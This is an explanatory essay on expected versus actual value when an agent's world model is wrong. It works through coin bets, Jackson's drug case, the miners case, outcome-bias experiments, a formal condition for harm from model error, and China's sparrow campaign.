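# Expected and actual value when an agent acts on an incomplete model of the world

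## What is the difference between the expected value and the actual value of an action?

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent takes each one to be. Its actual value is the value of the outcome that would in fact result if the agent took it. The standard rule in decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, is to choose the action with the highest expected value. Blaise Pascal argued for a pious life in roughly this way in the 1650s, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the rule the form best known in economics today. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The agent works out expected value from its world model, which is its own, possibly mistaken, account of which states are possible, how likely each is and what each action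 would lead to.

### States, actions and outcomes

The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the parts of a decision with a forager who has found a mushroom. It may be a delicious paddy straw or a lethal death cap.

| Action | It is a paddy straw (probability 0.8) | It is a death cap (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the mushroom | a good meal (+1) | death (−100) |
| Leave it alone | hunger (−1) | still hunger (−1) |

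Each row is an action open to the forager, and each column is a state, meaning the circumstances that determine which action leads to which outcome. Each cell holds an outcome and its utility, which measures how much the forager wants or dreads that outcome and need not involve money or self-interest. The number at the head of each column is a probability, the forager's degree of belief that the state is the actual one. The states, their probabilities and the assignment of outcomes to cells make up the world model. The utilities express what the forager cares about, and they stay fixed in everything that follows.

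The expected value of eating is the sum of each utility multiplied by the probability of its column: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Not eating has a utility of −1 whatever the mushroom is, so by the rule, the forager should leave it alone. Eating would have the higher expected value only if the forager put the probability of a death cap below about 2%.

The word "expected" is slightly misleading here, because anyone who eats the mushroom gets either +1 or −100, never −19.2. If the mushroom was in fact a paddy straw, eating it had an actual value of +1 and leaving it had an actual value of −1, so the forager who followed the rule chose the action with the lower actual value.

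### Bacon's definition

Many decision theories include a detailed account of expected value but no analysis of actual value. In *Actual value in decision theory* (2022), the philosopher Andrew Bacon finds this surprising because actual value seems to be the more basic notion, since an expectation has to be an expectation of something. He defines the actual value of an action as the utility of what would have happened had the agent taken it.

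Suppose a bet costs $1 and pays $6 if a coin lands heads, so the bettor ends up $5 ahead or $1 behind, and utility is measured in dollars. If the agent thinks the coin is fair, the expected value of taking the bet is 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × (−$1) = $2. If the coin lands tails, the actual value is −$1. The definition also covers an agent who declines. If somebody tosses the coin anyway and it lands tails, taking the bet had an actual value of −$1 and declining had an actual value of zero.

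Expected value is then an estimate of actual value. The agent multiplies each value *v* that the action might have by the probability that its actual value is *v*, and adds up the results. Bacon shows that a version of decision theory by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker can take this form, and contrasts it with rival theories.

### Model error and luck

The agent's model is wrong if the agent still thinks heads has a chance of 0.5 but the coin is biased and the real chance is 0.1. The true expected value weights each outcome by its real chance, which gives 0.1 × $5 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.40. The agent expected $2, so if the coin lands tails and it loses $1, it ends up $3 short. Of that shortfall, $2.40 is model error (the gap between $2 and −$0.40) and $0.60 is luck (the gap between −$0.40 and −$1).

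| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value by the model | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| True expected value | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| Actual value | −$1.00 | $5.00 |
| Model error (true expected minus expected) | −$2.40 | −$2.40 |
| Luck (actual minus true expected) | −$0.60 | $5.40 |

Only the model error is a fault in the model, since luck would remain even if the agent knew the exact chance of heads. An agent who knew that chance to be 0.1 and still took the bet would do $0.60 worse than the true expected value nine times in ten and $5.40 better one time in ten. These deviations average zero by definition, because the true expected value is the average outcome. Model error does not tend to cancel in this way. Over a hundred of these bets, the model forecasts a gain of $200, while the true expectation is a loss of $40. Luck typically moves the total by about $18 either way,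 so nearly all of the gap between the forecast and the actual total is model error.

In the right-hand column, the agent whose coin lands heads does $3 better than the model's forecast, even though the model is just as wrong as before.

The size of a model's error does not alone determine how much it matters to the choice. This bet is worth taking whenever the chance of heads is above one in six. If the real chance had been 0.3, the true expected value would have been $0.80. The model would have overstated it by $1.20, but betting would still have been better on average than not betting.

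Nor does a fault in the model imply carelessness in the agent. Two medical cases bring this out. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* a doctor recommends vaccinating an infant during a smallpox outbreak, knowing that about one child in a million dies from the vaccine, and the infant dies. The doctor's probabilities were right, so the whole of the loss is luck. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, imagines a respectable doctor handing over pills that are poisonous, to a patient who has no way of knowing it. The patient's model is badly wrong about the pills, and yet it's hard to see what the patient should have done differently. (Whether the expected or the actual value makes a choice right is a matter of dispute, and cases like these are where the two sides part.)

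### Three kinds of fault

Model error is a single number, but quite different mistakes can produce it.

The simplest flaw in a model is one wrong number in an otherwise sound table, and correcting that number repairs the model. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes in its chapter on the limits of real reasoners that people weighing inconclusive evidence often ignore the base rate, meaning how common the thing is to begin with. Suppose the forager goes by looks alone and puts the probability of a death cap at 1%, in a wood where one such mushroom in five is a death cap. By this estimate, eating has an expected value of −0.01, which is better than going hungry at −1, but its true expected value is −19.2.

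A wrong structure is harder to repair. The same text describes a student who decides whether to study for an exam by drawing up a table with two states, "will pass" and "won't pass". If passing is worth 10 and an evening of fun is worth 2, a student who passes gets 12 without studying and 10 with it, and a student who fails gets 2 without studying and 0 with it. Not studying therefore comes out 2 points ahead whatever probabilities the student assigns to the two states. But studying affects whether the student passes, and the table has no place to record that. The student's model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its unknown quantities matches how the world works.

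The solution is to redefine the states so that the choice doesn't influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) does this for a smoker deciding whether to quit. It says the states should describe how the smoker's body is disposed to react to smoking, not how long the smoker lives. For the student, the states could be "would pass either way", "would pass only by studying" and "would fail either way". With probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, studying has an expected value of 9 and not studying has an expected value of 6.

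The last kind of fault is incompleteness, where the model leaves out states, outcomes or causal links that matter to the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Savage's theory with a walker who is choosing whether to carry an umbrella. The table has columns for rain and no rain, and a walker with an umbrella has a comfortable stroll in both. It has no column for a gale that turns the umbrella inside out. The probabilities of the two listed states already add up to 1, so the table contains no probability for the gale that the walker could correct. The walker could reserve some probability for unlisted states, but only after suspecting that the list was too short. Forgetting an option, like the shopper who comes home without the soap, is a similar fault, because every value in the table may be accurate even though the best action is missing from it.

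These categories overlap. The student's table could equally be said to leave out the link between studying and passing. Separating them is still useful because each calls for a different repair, and the size of the error doesn't show which repair is needed. For example, the coin bet can have a true expected value of −$0.40 because the coin is biased, as above. It can also have that value if the coin is fair but the opponent pays up on only one win in five (0.5 × 0.2 × $6 − $1), a possibility the agent's model leaves out. Or the person tossing may have the skill to bring up heads one time in ten when somebody has bet on it and half the time otherwise, in which case no single probability of heads is correct. Now suppose the agent, after some losses, settles on 0.1 as the chance of heads and switches to betting on tails. The new bet is worth $4.40 on average against the biased coin, but still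 −$0.40 against the defaulting opponent.

### When nothing settles what would have happened

Bacon's definition is easiest to apply when someone tosses the coin whatever the agent decides. If the agent declines the bet and nobody tosses the coin, it is less clear what the bet would have paid.

Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that there is no answer, not even an unknown one. If the coin had been tossed, it might have landed tails, so it is false that it would have landed heads. By the same reasoning, it is false that it would have landed tails. David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different, has the same implication. On that account, "if the coin had been tossed, it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all the possible situations most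 similar to ours in which it is tossed. In some of them it lands heads and in others tails.

Stalnaker's account differs in holding that there is always exactly one closest situation, although it may be indeterminate which one that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains that, given a further technical condition, this uniqueness assumption goes together with conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any supposition, a given thing either would have happened or would not have. On this principle, the coin either would have landed heads or would not have.

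Bacon relies on conditional excluded middle, and an example shows why it is useful. Consider a bet that loses $99 if a coin lands heads and $100 if it lands tails. If "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, an agent who is sure of that gives each a probability of zero. The bet's expected value is then zero, the same as not betting, even though it is certain to lose money. Under conditional excluded middle, one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities add up to 1 and the bet's expected value is between −$99 and −$100. Indeterminacy alone causes much less trouble. For the coin in the pocket, the actual value of the $1 bet is either $5 or −$1, with no fact as to which, and the expected value is still $2.

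Defenders of the principle can compare counterfactuals to predictions. "This coin will land heads" may be true now even though the toss is a matter of chance, and "would" is grammatically the past tense of "will", so perhaps a counterfactual is a prediction made from a starting point that never came about. Hájek finds the analogy suggestive but rejects it. Events eventually prove most predictions right or wrong, but they can't do this for a toss that never takes place, so whatever made the counterfactual true would have to be a brute extra fact that left no trace in anything that did happen. Khoo argues in *No fact of the middle* that there are no such facts, and that nobody would know them if there were.

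Hájek argues that determinism doesn't settle what would have happened if you had acted differently. In a deterministic world, the starting conditions and the laws of nature fix everything afterwards, but "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't fully specify the starting conditions. It doesn't say whether you would have walked in at one millisecond or the next, and such small differences can alter which children people later conceive, and so the rest of history. Specifying the exact millisecond doesn't help much, because nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond and not the next, so the action would no longer be a real option. The state of the rest of the world would also still be unspecified.

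The difficulty applies to harm as well as to coins. On one common account, an event harms people to the extent that they would have been better off without it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as the best physical theories suggest, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person indeterminate, over a range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. To avoid this result, a theory of counterfactuals must let us ignore atypical scenarios, and they treat that alternative as the other half of a dilemma for the account of harm.

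The problem seems manageable in everyday use. When the agent takes the bet and the coin lands, the actual value is the value of what happened, and the division into model error and luck works. Even Hájek, who thinks most counterfactuals are false, concedes that common sense supports short-term, unspecific ones, such as the claim that an evening at the pub would have been fun for an hour or two. The problem is worst for actions not taken and for consequences far in the future.

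John Broome takes the more radical position, as Bacon reports it, that expected value is the only kind of value, so there is no prior quantity for it to estimate. Part of the reasoning appears in Broome's chapter *The Coherence of Good* (1991), which argues that the relation "better than" obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. If so, goodness can be represented by a function that scores an uncertain prospect as the probability-weighted average of the scores of its possible results. One point in the view's favor is that winning $6 is good because of what the money may lead to, which is also uncertain, so a cell in a decision table looks more like another gamble than a final result. But accepting the view means giving up the ordinary idea that a bettor who loses a dollar has ended up with something worse than the bet was worth.

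### What the real chances have to be like

True expected value avoids the puzzle about untossed coins, since a coin in a pocket can have a chance of landing heads if tossed. For this reason Hájek recommends that the objective value of an action be the average value of its possible consequences, weighted by their chances, given the action, at the time of choice. This requires real chances, which are features of the world and not of anybody's opinion. Some philosophers identify such chances with frequencies, others with physical tendencies, and others with the probabilities in the best overall summary of the world's events. Hájek takes no side, but he does assume that chances attach to everything that matters to a choice, which is a large assumption for an event with no close precedent.

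An agent can rank actions by expected value without knowing the expected value of each. Someone who waits until after rush hour to drive across town can be confident that the expected journey is shorter without knowing the average length of either journey. Splitting a $3 shortfall into $2.40 and $0.60, however, does require numerical values.

It also requires deciding how finely to describe the world. Suppose the exact force and spin at the moment of release already ensure that the coin lands tails. On that description, the chance of heads is zero, the true expected value is −$1, and the entire $3 is model error rather than luck. Hájek points out that the result of a toss is very sensitive to how the coin leaves the hand, but that the chance of heads stays the same across different people, heights and times of tossing. That stability suggests a reply, because it makes 0.1 the natural figure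 for the biased coin. Without such stability, the line between a bad model and bad luck is probably partly a matter of choice.

Lewis's Principal Principle holds that a rational agent who knows the chance of an event has a credence equal to that chance, and one who doesn't know it averages over the candidates. Suppose an agent is sure that the coin is biased but doesn't know in which direction, and so gives equal credence to a chance of 0.1 and a chance of 0.9. The average is 0.5 and the expected value of the bet is $2, the same as for the agent who took the coin to be fair. The model error is −$2.40 for both, even though the agent who knew the coin was biased had considered the true chance.

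## Should a choice be judged by its expected or its actual value?

A forager who leaves a harmless mushroom alone may have chosen the action with the higher expected value and the lower actual value. Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice is right. The dispute matters most to consequentialists, who hold that an action's rightness depends on its consequences and so must say whether they mean its actual consequences or the ones the agent had reason to expect. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, describes a driver who could speed through a junction late at night to get home in time to send an email that saves many people a lot of money. Speeding carries a small chance of a fatal crash, but in fact no car is coming. On the actual-value view, which G. E. Moore defended in *Ethics* (1912) and Fred Feldman has defended since the 1980s, speeding through is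 right. On the expected-value view of Frank Jackson and Michael Zimmerman, the answer depends on how the small chance of a crash weighs against the money, whether or not a car is actually coming.

### A doctor with three drugs, and ten miners

Jackson's best-known argument uses a case from 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill cannot tell which is which. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) adds numbers to a version of the case (the labels here are Jackson's).

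| Prescription | B is the cure (probability 0.5) | C is the cure (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Drug B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Nothing | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Jackson says that Jill should prescribe drug A, although A is not the best drug in either column. Jill knows before she writes the prescription that the cure, whichever drug it is, would be 25 points better than A. But A does better on average because it falls short of the best drug by only 25 in each column, while B falls short by 0 in one column and 200 in the other, an average of 100. If Jill chose the drug most likely to be the best, she would rule out A, which has no chance of being the best.

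The miners case has the same structure. Derek Parfit put it forward in 1988, drawing on an earlier example by Donald Regan. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) discusses a version in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live, and if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should therefore block neither, although they know that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone.

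These recommendations depend on how unsure the agent is, and with enough evidence the two standards lead to the same choice. The rescuers should block shaft A once they are more than 90% confident that the miners are in it, and Jill should prescribe B once she is more than 87.5% confident that it is the cure.

### Can the actual-value view accommodate these cases?

Moore distinguished whether an action is right from whether its agent deserves blame. According to Smith's *Subjective Rightness*, he concluded that the action with the best consequences is right even if the person who does it expects bad consequences and deserves blame for choosing it. A defender of actual value can likewise say that Jill acts wrongly in prescribing A but that nobody should blame her. In 1986 Feldman considered a case with this structure and held that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact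 be best. Mason concedes that the example alone is no argument against someone who accepts that verdict.

Accepting it is more awkward here than in an ordinary case of bad luck. A doctor who unknowingly hands over poison does something wrong but has ignorance as an excuse. But Jill knows that A is the wrong drug by Moore's standard. Her ignorance explains why she can't pick out the right drug, but not why she should prescribe one she knows is wrong.

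Feldman also argues that the expected-value view is no easier to use than the actual-value view, although its supporters often say that a practical theory has to use expected value because agents can't know which action would turn out best. A real Jill could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, and different doses and combinations give her well over a million alternatives. Each has thousands of possible outcomes, if an outcome is a complete way the world might go. She would need a value and a probability for every outcome, and her patient would die before she finished the calculation. Some supporters, such as J. J. C. Smart, reply that rough estimates will do. Feldman asks why rough guesses about actual value wouldn't do equally well.

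This is a good reply to anyone who prefers expected value because it is easy to calculate, but it has less force against the drug case. Jill will prescribe B or C if she guesses which drug would actually be best, and A if she roughly estimates expected values. So the choice of standard matters even when she applies both carelessly. Feldman also allows that calculating expected value can make sense when there are only a few alternatives and their success rates are on record, which is close to Jill's situation as Jackson describes it.

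Persson (2008), in *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do*, proposes as a compromise that we ought to do what maximizes actual value but ought to *try* to do what maximizes expected value. Jill therefore ought to give John the cure, but ought to try to give him drug A. Persson argues that a consequentialist can consistently hold both claims. But only the second can guide Jill while she is deciding, so accepting the compromise means accepting Jackson's whole position on what to prescribe.

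Another problem for the actual-value view is that it compares what an agent did with what the alternatives would have led to, and there may be no fact about what they would have led to. Hájek gives the case of a psychopath who is thinking of connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that it goes off if the coin lands heads. If the psychopath did this, billions of people might die, but it isn't true that they would. A theory based only on what would happen therefore leaves out most of what is wrong with the plan. It can include the exposure to risk as something bad that would happen, but Hájek thinks this still gives too little weight to the possible deaths.

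Hájek's objection is a problem for the full theory, which counts every consequence of an action until the end of history. It doesn't affect the drug and miner cases, because the relevant facts there are already settled. The miners are in one shaft or the other, and something about John's body presumably determines which drug will cure him.

Hájek's remedy, weighting consequences by their real chances, amounts to judging an action by its true expected value. In Feldman's account, Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies say a moral agent should ideally maximize this value. But if John's blood type already guarantees that B will cure him, the real chance of a cure from B is 1, and B's true expected value is 100, the same as its actual value. A is then the wrong drug by this standard too. Oddie and Menzies therefore add a separate rule for choosing, which is to average over the possible chances, as Lewis's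 Principal Principle does. The average chance of a cure from B is 0.5, and the expected values are again 75 for A and 0 for B. So if A is the right choice, it is right because of Jill's information rather than the real chances.

### When the agent doesn't know that its model is wrong

Jill and the rescuers know which facts they are missing. Their tables have a column for each possibility, which is why the cautious option has the highest expected value. An agent with an undetected error in its model has no column for the possibility it has missed.

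Smith describes Tom, a security guard in a skyscraper that an airplane has just hit. Tom believes the elevators will stop working, so he tells the office workers to take the stairs. The stairs take too long and the building collapses with everyone inside, although the elevators ran long enough to have saved them all. Tom's belief was reasonable, and he had no reason, given his model, to hedge.

Hindsight seems to affect the two kinds of case differently. Suppose the rescuers guess, block shaft A and save all ten miners. Andrić argues that they should still think afterwards that they took an irresponsible risk and acted wrongly. He contrasts them with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing so. When Oedipus learned who they were, he concluded that his actions had been wrong all along, although they had seemed right. The miners case therefore favors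 expected value, while the Oedipus case favors actual value. Andrić notes this tension but does not resolve it.

The tension may ease if "wrong" has more than one sense. Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) distinguishes what we ought to do given the facts, given the evidence available to us, and given what we believe. The coin bet, which costs $1 and pays $6 on heads, can illustrate all three. Suppose the coin is about to land heads. The agent believes that the coin is fair, but has an unread record of a thousand tosses of it, only a hundred of which were heads.

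| Sense of "ought" | Probability of heads | Value of betting | What the agent ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given its beliefs | 0.5 | $2.00 | bet |
| Given the evidence | 0.1 | −$0.40 | decline |
| Given the facts | 1 | $5.00 | bet |

The agent bets and wins, so the bet looks right given both its beliefs and the result, and only the middle row shows the mistake. The last row assumes that the facts include how the coin will land. If they include only its real chance of landing heads, the agent ought to decline in that sense too. Oedipus did wrong given the facts, but not given his beliefs or his evidence. A rescuer who guesses correctly does wrong given the evidence but right given the facts.

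Parfit held that someone deciding what to do can ignore the first of these senses, because one can act on the facts only by acting on what one believes them to be. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, show that this isn't always so. The rescuers know that the best action is either to block shaft A or to block shaft B. Both are ways of blocking a shaft, so they know that, given the facts, they ought to block a shaft. They could easily do so, but it would be reckless. Knowledge of what the facts require may therefore be a bad guide if it is incomplete, even when it is certain.

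For Tom, however, Parfit's claim is correct. Tom believes that the facts require using the stairs, so if he tried to follow the facts instead of his beliefs, he would still send everyone down the same stairs. An agent can't use actual value to avoid an error it doesn't suspect, and expected value doesn't help either, because the agent calculates it from the faulty model. At most, the expected-value view implies that Tom chose well given the model he had.

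### Whose information should set the expected value?

An engineer who knew that the elevators were sound would have calculated a different expected value for Tom's instruction. *Reference Frames for Expected Value*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses how expected value depends on what the person calculating it knows. Its example is someone who buys a lottery ticket expecting to win, and wins. The purchase had a positive expected value by the player's estimate, but an observer who knew the odds would have called it negative. A genius who could simulate the whole universe would have called it positive before the draw, and everyone would after it. The post expresses doubt that anyone can fairly single out the observer's estimate as the right one, since it seems arbitrary to say that the player should have known a little more but not too much more. It ends by suggesting that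 we try to judge people less.

The choice of observer seems less arbitrary once we consider what the player could have found out, which includes the lottery odds but not the winning number. Mason points out that anyone proposing a theory must choose between using the agent's own beliefs, probabilities and values and using some improved version of them. Mason prefers those of a reasonable agent in the same circumstances, because the agent's own beliefs might be crazy and a fully rational agent would never get into many of the situations that real people face. This standard is vague in borderline cases, but it lets us judge buying the ticket a bad choice without expecting anyone to foresee the draw.

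A standard based on someone else's information is harder to use for making a choice. In an example of Smith's that Mason discusses, a doctor named Harry must choose among three treatments, any of which might cure the patient. At worst, the patient could lose the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second and the right hand with the third, each worse than the last. Harry doesn't know how likely these outcomes are. A colleague who does know tells him only that the first treatment doesn't have the highest expected value. Harry still can't tell which of the other two does, and the first has the mildest worst case, so it may remain the sensible choice. He is now in Jill's position, with the colleague's expected value in place of actual value. Mason replies that the example raises no problem if the relevant expected value is Harry's own, because the colleague's remark doesn't tell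 him which treatment is best on *his* information. That seems right when the aim is to choose. If the colleague also gave Harry the probabilities, they would become part of his information and change his expected values.

### Do people judge decisions by their outcomes?

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its result. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 has a heart condition that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision twice, at widely separated points in the questionnaire. Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation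 succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after good outcomes than after bad ones. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

Participants might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated the choices from −30 to 30. Turning down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Ratings also varied with the results of gambles that were turned down. Accepting the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

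In the fifth experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Students read about a partner who would win $20 for each of them by drawing a red card. The partner drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after drawing a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after drawing a red card. Of the 29 students whose partner switched after a red card and won again, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 whose partner switched after a black card and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

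In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes or remember an earlier answer. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

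Only 44 of the participants said outcomes should not count, and they showed the bias too, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Most of the others said outcomes should count, so they were following a standard they accepted. The replication is strong evidence that outcomes influence judgments, but weaker evidence that people are breaking their own rules. Something like the actual-value view may be common outside philosophy. The study also had no group that read the case without an outcome, so it can't show whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them.

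### What each standard is good for

An agent has to choose by its own expected value, but it can often get better information first. If a blood test would tell Jill which drug is the cure, she could expect 100 points instead of 75, so the test is worth up to 25 points to her.

An adviser who knows more should guide the listener to the action that is best on the adviser's information, and should say enough for the listener to take it. Someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A should tell the rescuers. "You ought to block a shaft" would be true given the facts, but rescuers who followed that advice without knowing which shaft to block would have an even chance of drowning all the miners.

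Blame doesn't closely follow either value. Smith describes a second guard, Joan, who sends her ex-husband's colleagues to the elevators because she believes the elevators will fail, and saves their lives. Joan is plainly to blame, although the actual value was excellent. Feldman shows that expected value can also mislead. A doctor who has been drinking gives up on the calculations and hands over the first free sample in the drawer, which happens to have the highest expected value on the evidence. A careful doctor checks the figures twice and prescribes the wrong treatment because a burst of solar radiation has disturbed the calculator. Only the first doctor deserves blame, so blame seems to depend on how the agent reached the decision. A commenter on *Reference Frames for Expected Value* gives a practical reason for judging past choices this way: we judge them partly to tell people what to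 imitate, and nobody can imitate buying a winning ticket.

A model has to be tested against actual results, because an expected value calculated from the model can't show that the model is wrong. The outcome effect in the experiments counts as a bias only because the participants knew the true probabilities. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the probabilities are uncertain, or when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a hospital reports that an operation kills 8% of patients, but an inspector thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 8% or 40%. If the next patient dies, the inspector should raise the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 83%. If the patient survives, the inspector should lower it only to about 39%. One death therefore justifies doubting the hospital's figure, but not condemning a physician who had good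 reason to trust it.

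## How can an agent lower the quantity it is trying to raise?

An agent can follow the expected-value rule faithfully and still end up, on average, with less of what it wants than if it had done nothing. This happens when its model overestimates the value of the chosen action by more than the gain it predicts, even without bad luck or a conflict of aims.

### The condition for harm

M(*a*) is the expected value of an action *a* under the agent's model, and T(*a*) is its true expected value. The default, *d*, is what happens if the agent does nothing new. The agent lowers the quantity it wants to raise when it chooses an action for which M(*a*) is greater than M(*d*) but T(*a*) is less than T(*d*).

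The model error of an action is E(a) = T(a) − M(a), so the true gain over the default is

T(a) − T(d) = [M(a) − M(d)] + [E(a) − E(d)].

The true gain is the predicted gain plus the difference between the two errors. An error that affects every action equally cancels out, so a farmer who overestimates every harvest by 20 tons will plant the same crop as one who forecasts perfectly. An action does harm only if the agent overestimates its value, relative to the default, by more than the predicted gain. In the earlier coin bet, an error of $2.40 exceeded the predicted gain of $2, but an error of $1.20 did not.

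The default is what would have happened without the action, which is easy to confuse with the way things were before. If a farmer sprays a field in a drought year, the harvest may be smaller than last year's even though the spray helped. The right comparison is with this year's harvest from the same field without the spray. Nobody can observe that harvest once the farmer has sprayed, so any claim of harm depends on a stand-in for it, such as the harvest from the unsprayed field next door.

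### How large an error is safe?

An agent rarely knows the exact errors in its model's estimates, but it may know a limit on them. Suppose the model misjudges the true expected value of every action, including the default, by at most *e*. At worst, it overrates the chosen action by *e* and underrates the default by *e*, so the true gain in expected value is at least the predicted gain minus 2*e*. If the predicted gain exceeds 2*e*, the chosen action must have a higher true expected value than the default.

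Suppose the model's forecasts are off by at most *e* = 3, and its forecast for the default is 100. An action with a forecast of 110 is worth at least 107 and the default at most 103, so the action is better than the default. An action with a forecast of 105 could be worth only 102, which is less than the default if the default is worth 103.

Similar reasoning limits how far the agent can fall short of the best available action, *b*. Since the agent chose *a*, the model's estimate for *b* is no higher than its estimate for *a*. Then T(b) ≤ M(b) + *e* ≤ M(a) + *e* ≤ T(a) + 2*e*, so the shortfall is at most 2*e*.

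The safety margin can be smaller if the agent knows the default well. A farmer with decades of records for an untreated field may know its average yield almost exactly, and then a predicted gain of more than *e* is enough.

The guarantee is about averages, so a safe choice can still turn out badly by chance. A more serious limitation is that *e* has to cover every action the agent might choose, including those nobody has tried. If a model is off by 1 for familiar actions and by 40 for one drastic action, *e* is 40. The drastic action may well have the highest forecast, particularly since choosing the highest of several uncertain forecasts tends to favor overrated actions. The agent also can't work out *e* from an incomplete model, because the model contains no information about the size of what it omits.

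### When more effort does more damage

Suppose a government wants to increase the grain harvest by killing birds. Its model includes only the grain that birds eat, and predicts a yield of 100 + 0.2*k* if the government kills *k* per cent of the birds. But the birds also eat insects, and insect damage accelerates as the birds disappear, so the true yield is 100 + 0.2*k* − 0.004*k*².

| Birds killed | Predicted yield | True yield | Model error |
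|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 102 | 101.6 | −0.4 |
| 25% | 105 | 102.5 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 110 | 100 | −10 |
| 100% | 120 | 80 | −40 |

Killing twice as many birds doubles the predicted gain but quadruples the error. The true yield peaks at 102.5 when the government kills a quarter of the birds. At 50%, the error cancels the entire predicted gain, and killing more than that makes the yield lower than it would be with no campaign.

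The model's forecast is a straight line with no peak, so a government that follows it kills as many birds as it can. The resulting yield depends on how many birds the government can reach. A government that can reach only 20% of them gets a yield of 102.4, which is almost the best possible. A government with the same model and goal that can reach all of them gets 80.

A small trial would probably not expose the problem. Killing 10% of the birds gives a yield of 101.6 instead of the predicted 102, and ordinary variation in the weather could easily hide that difference. Even if the government measured the result perfectly and lowered its estimate of the gain from 0.2 to 0.16 per percentage point of birds killed, it would still forecast a yield of 116 from killing every bird, and would go ahead with the plan.

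Under the guarantee, the government can avoid harm by limiting its options. Over the full range of options, *e* is 40, and no predicted gain comes close to that. If the government limits killing to 40% of the birds, *e* falls to 6.4. The government knows the yield with no killing exactly, so a predicted gain larger than *e* is enough to rule out harm, and killing 40% has a predicted gain of 8.

### China's sparrow campaign

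In 1958 China set out to kill all its sparrows. Mao Zedong had heard from farmers in 1955 that the birds ate grain, and he put them on a list of four pests to eliminate nationwide, alongside flies, mosquitoes and rats. Millions of state employees and volunteers destroyed nests and eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Within two years sparrows were close to extinct in China. The government put the number of birds killed at two billion, but researchers are skeptical of that figure because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate, according to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), an interview with an economist who has studied the campaign.

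An estimated 16.5 to 45 million people died in the Great Famine between 1959 and 1961. Historians had long suspected that the campaign contributed to the famine, and *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much.

Nobody counted sparrows in China in the 1950s, so the researchers estimated how well each county suited sparrows. They used a standard ecological model to identify the soils, elevations, temperatures and rainfall of places where birdwatchers have recently reported sparrows, then scored each county by how well it matched. Officials had inflated the harvest statistics of the time, so the researchers instead used county gazetteers, which are local histories that committees published decades later. These covered 421 counties that grew rice and 495 that grew wheat. The researchers compared how harvests changed after 1957 in counties with high and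 low scores. They used the low-scoring counties to estimate the default, because those counties went through the same upheavals but had fewer sparrows to lose.

Harvests in the two groups had followed similar paths before the campaign. From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation higher in suitability (roughly a typical difference between counties) lost an additional 5.3% of the average county's rice output and 8.7% of its wheat output. These losses already account for the grain saved from sparrows. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the suitable counties, especially after 1960, when the state let farmers plant them on private plots. This fits the explanation that insects caused the grain losses, since a drought or labor shortage should have hurt sweet potatoes too.

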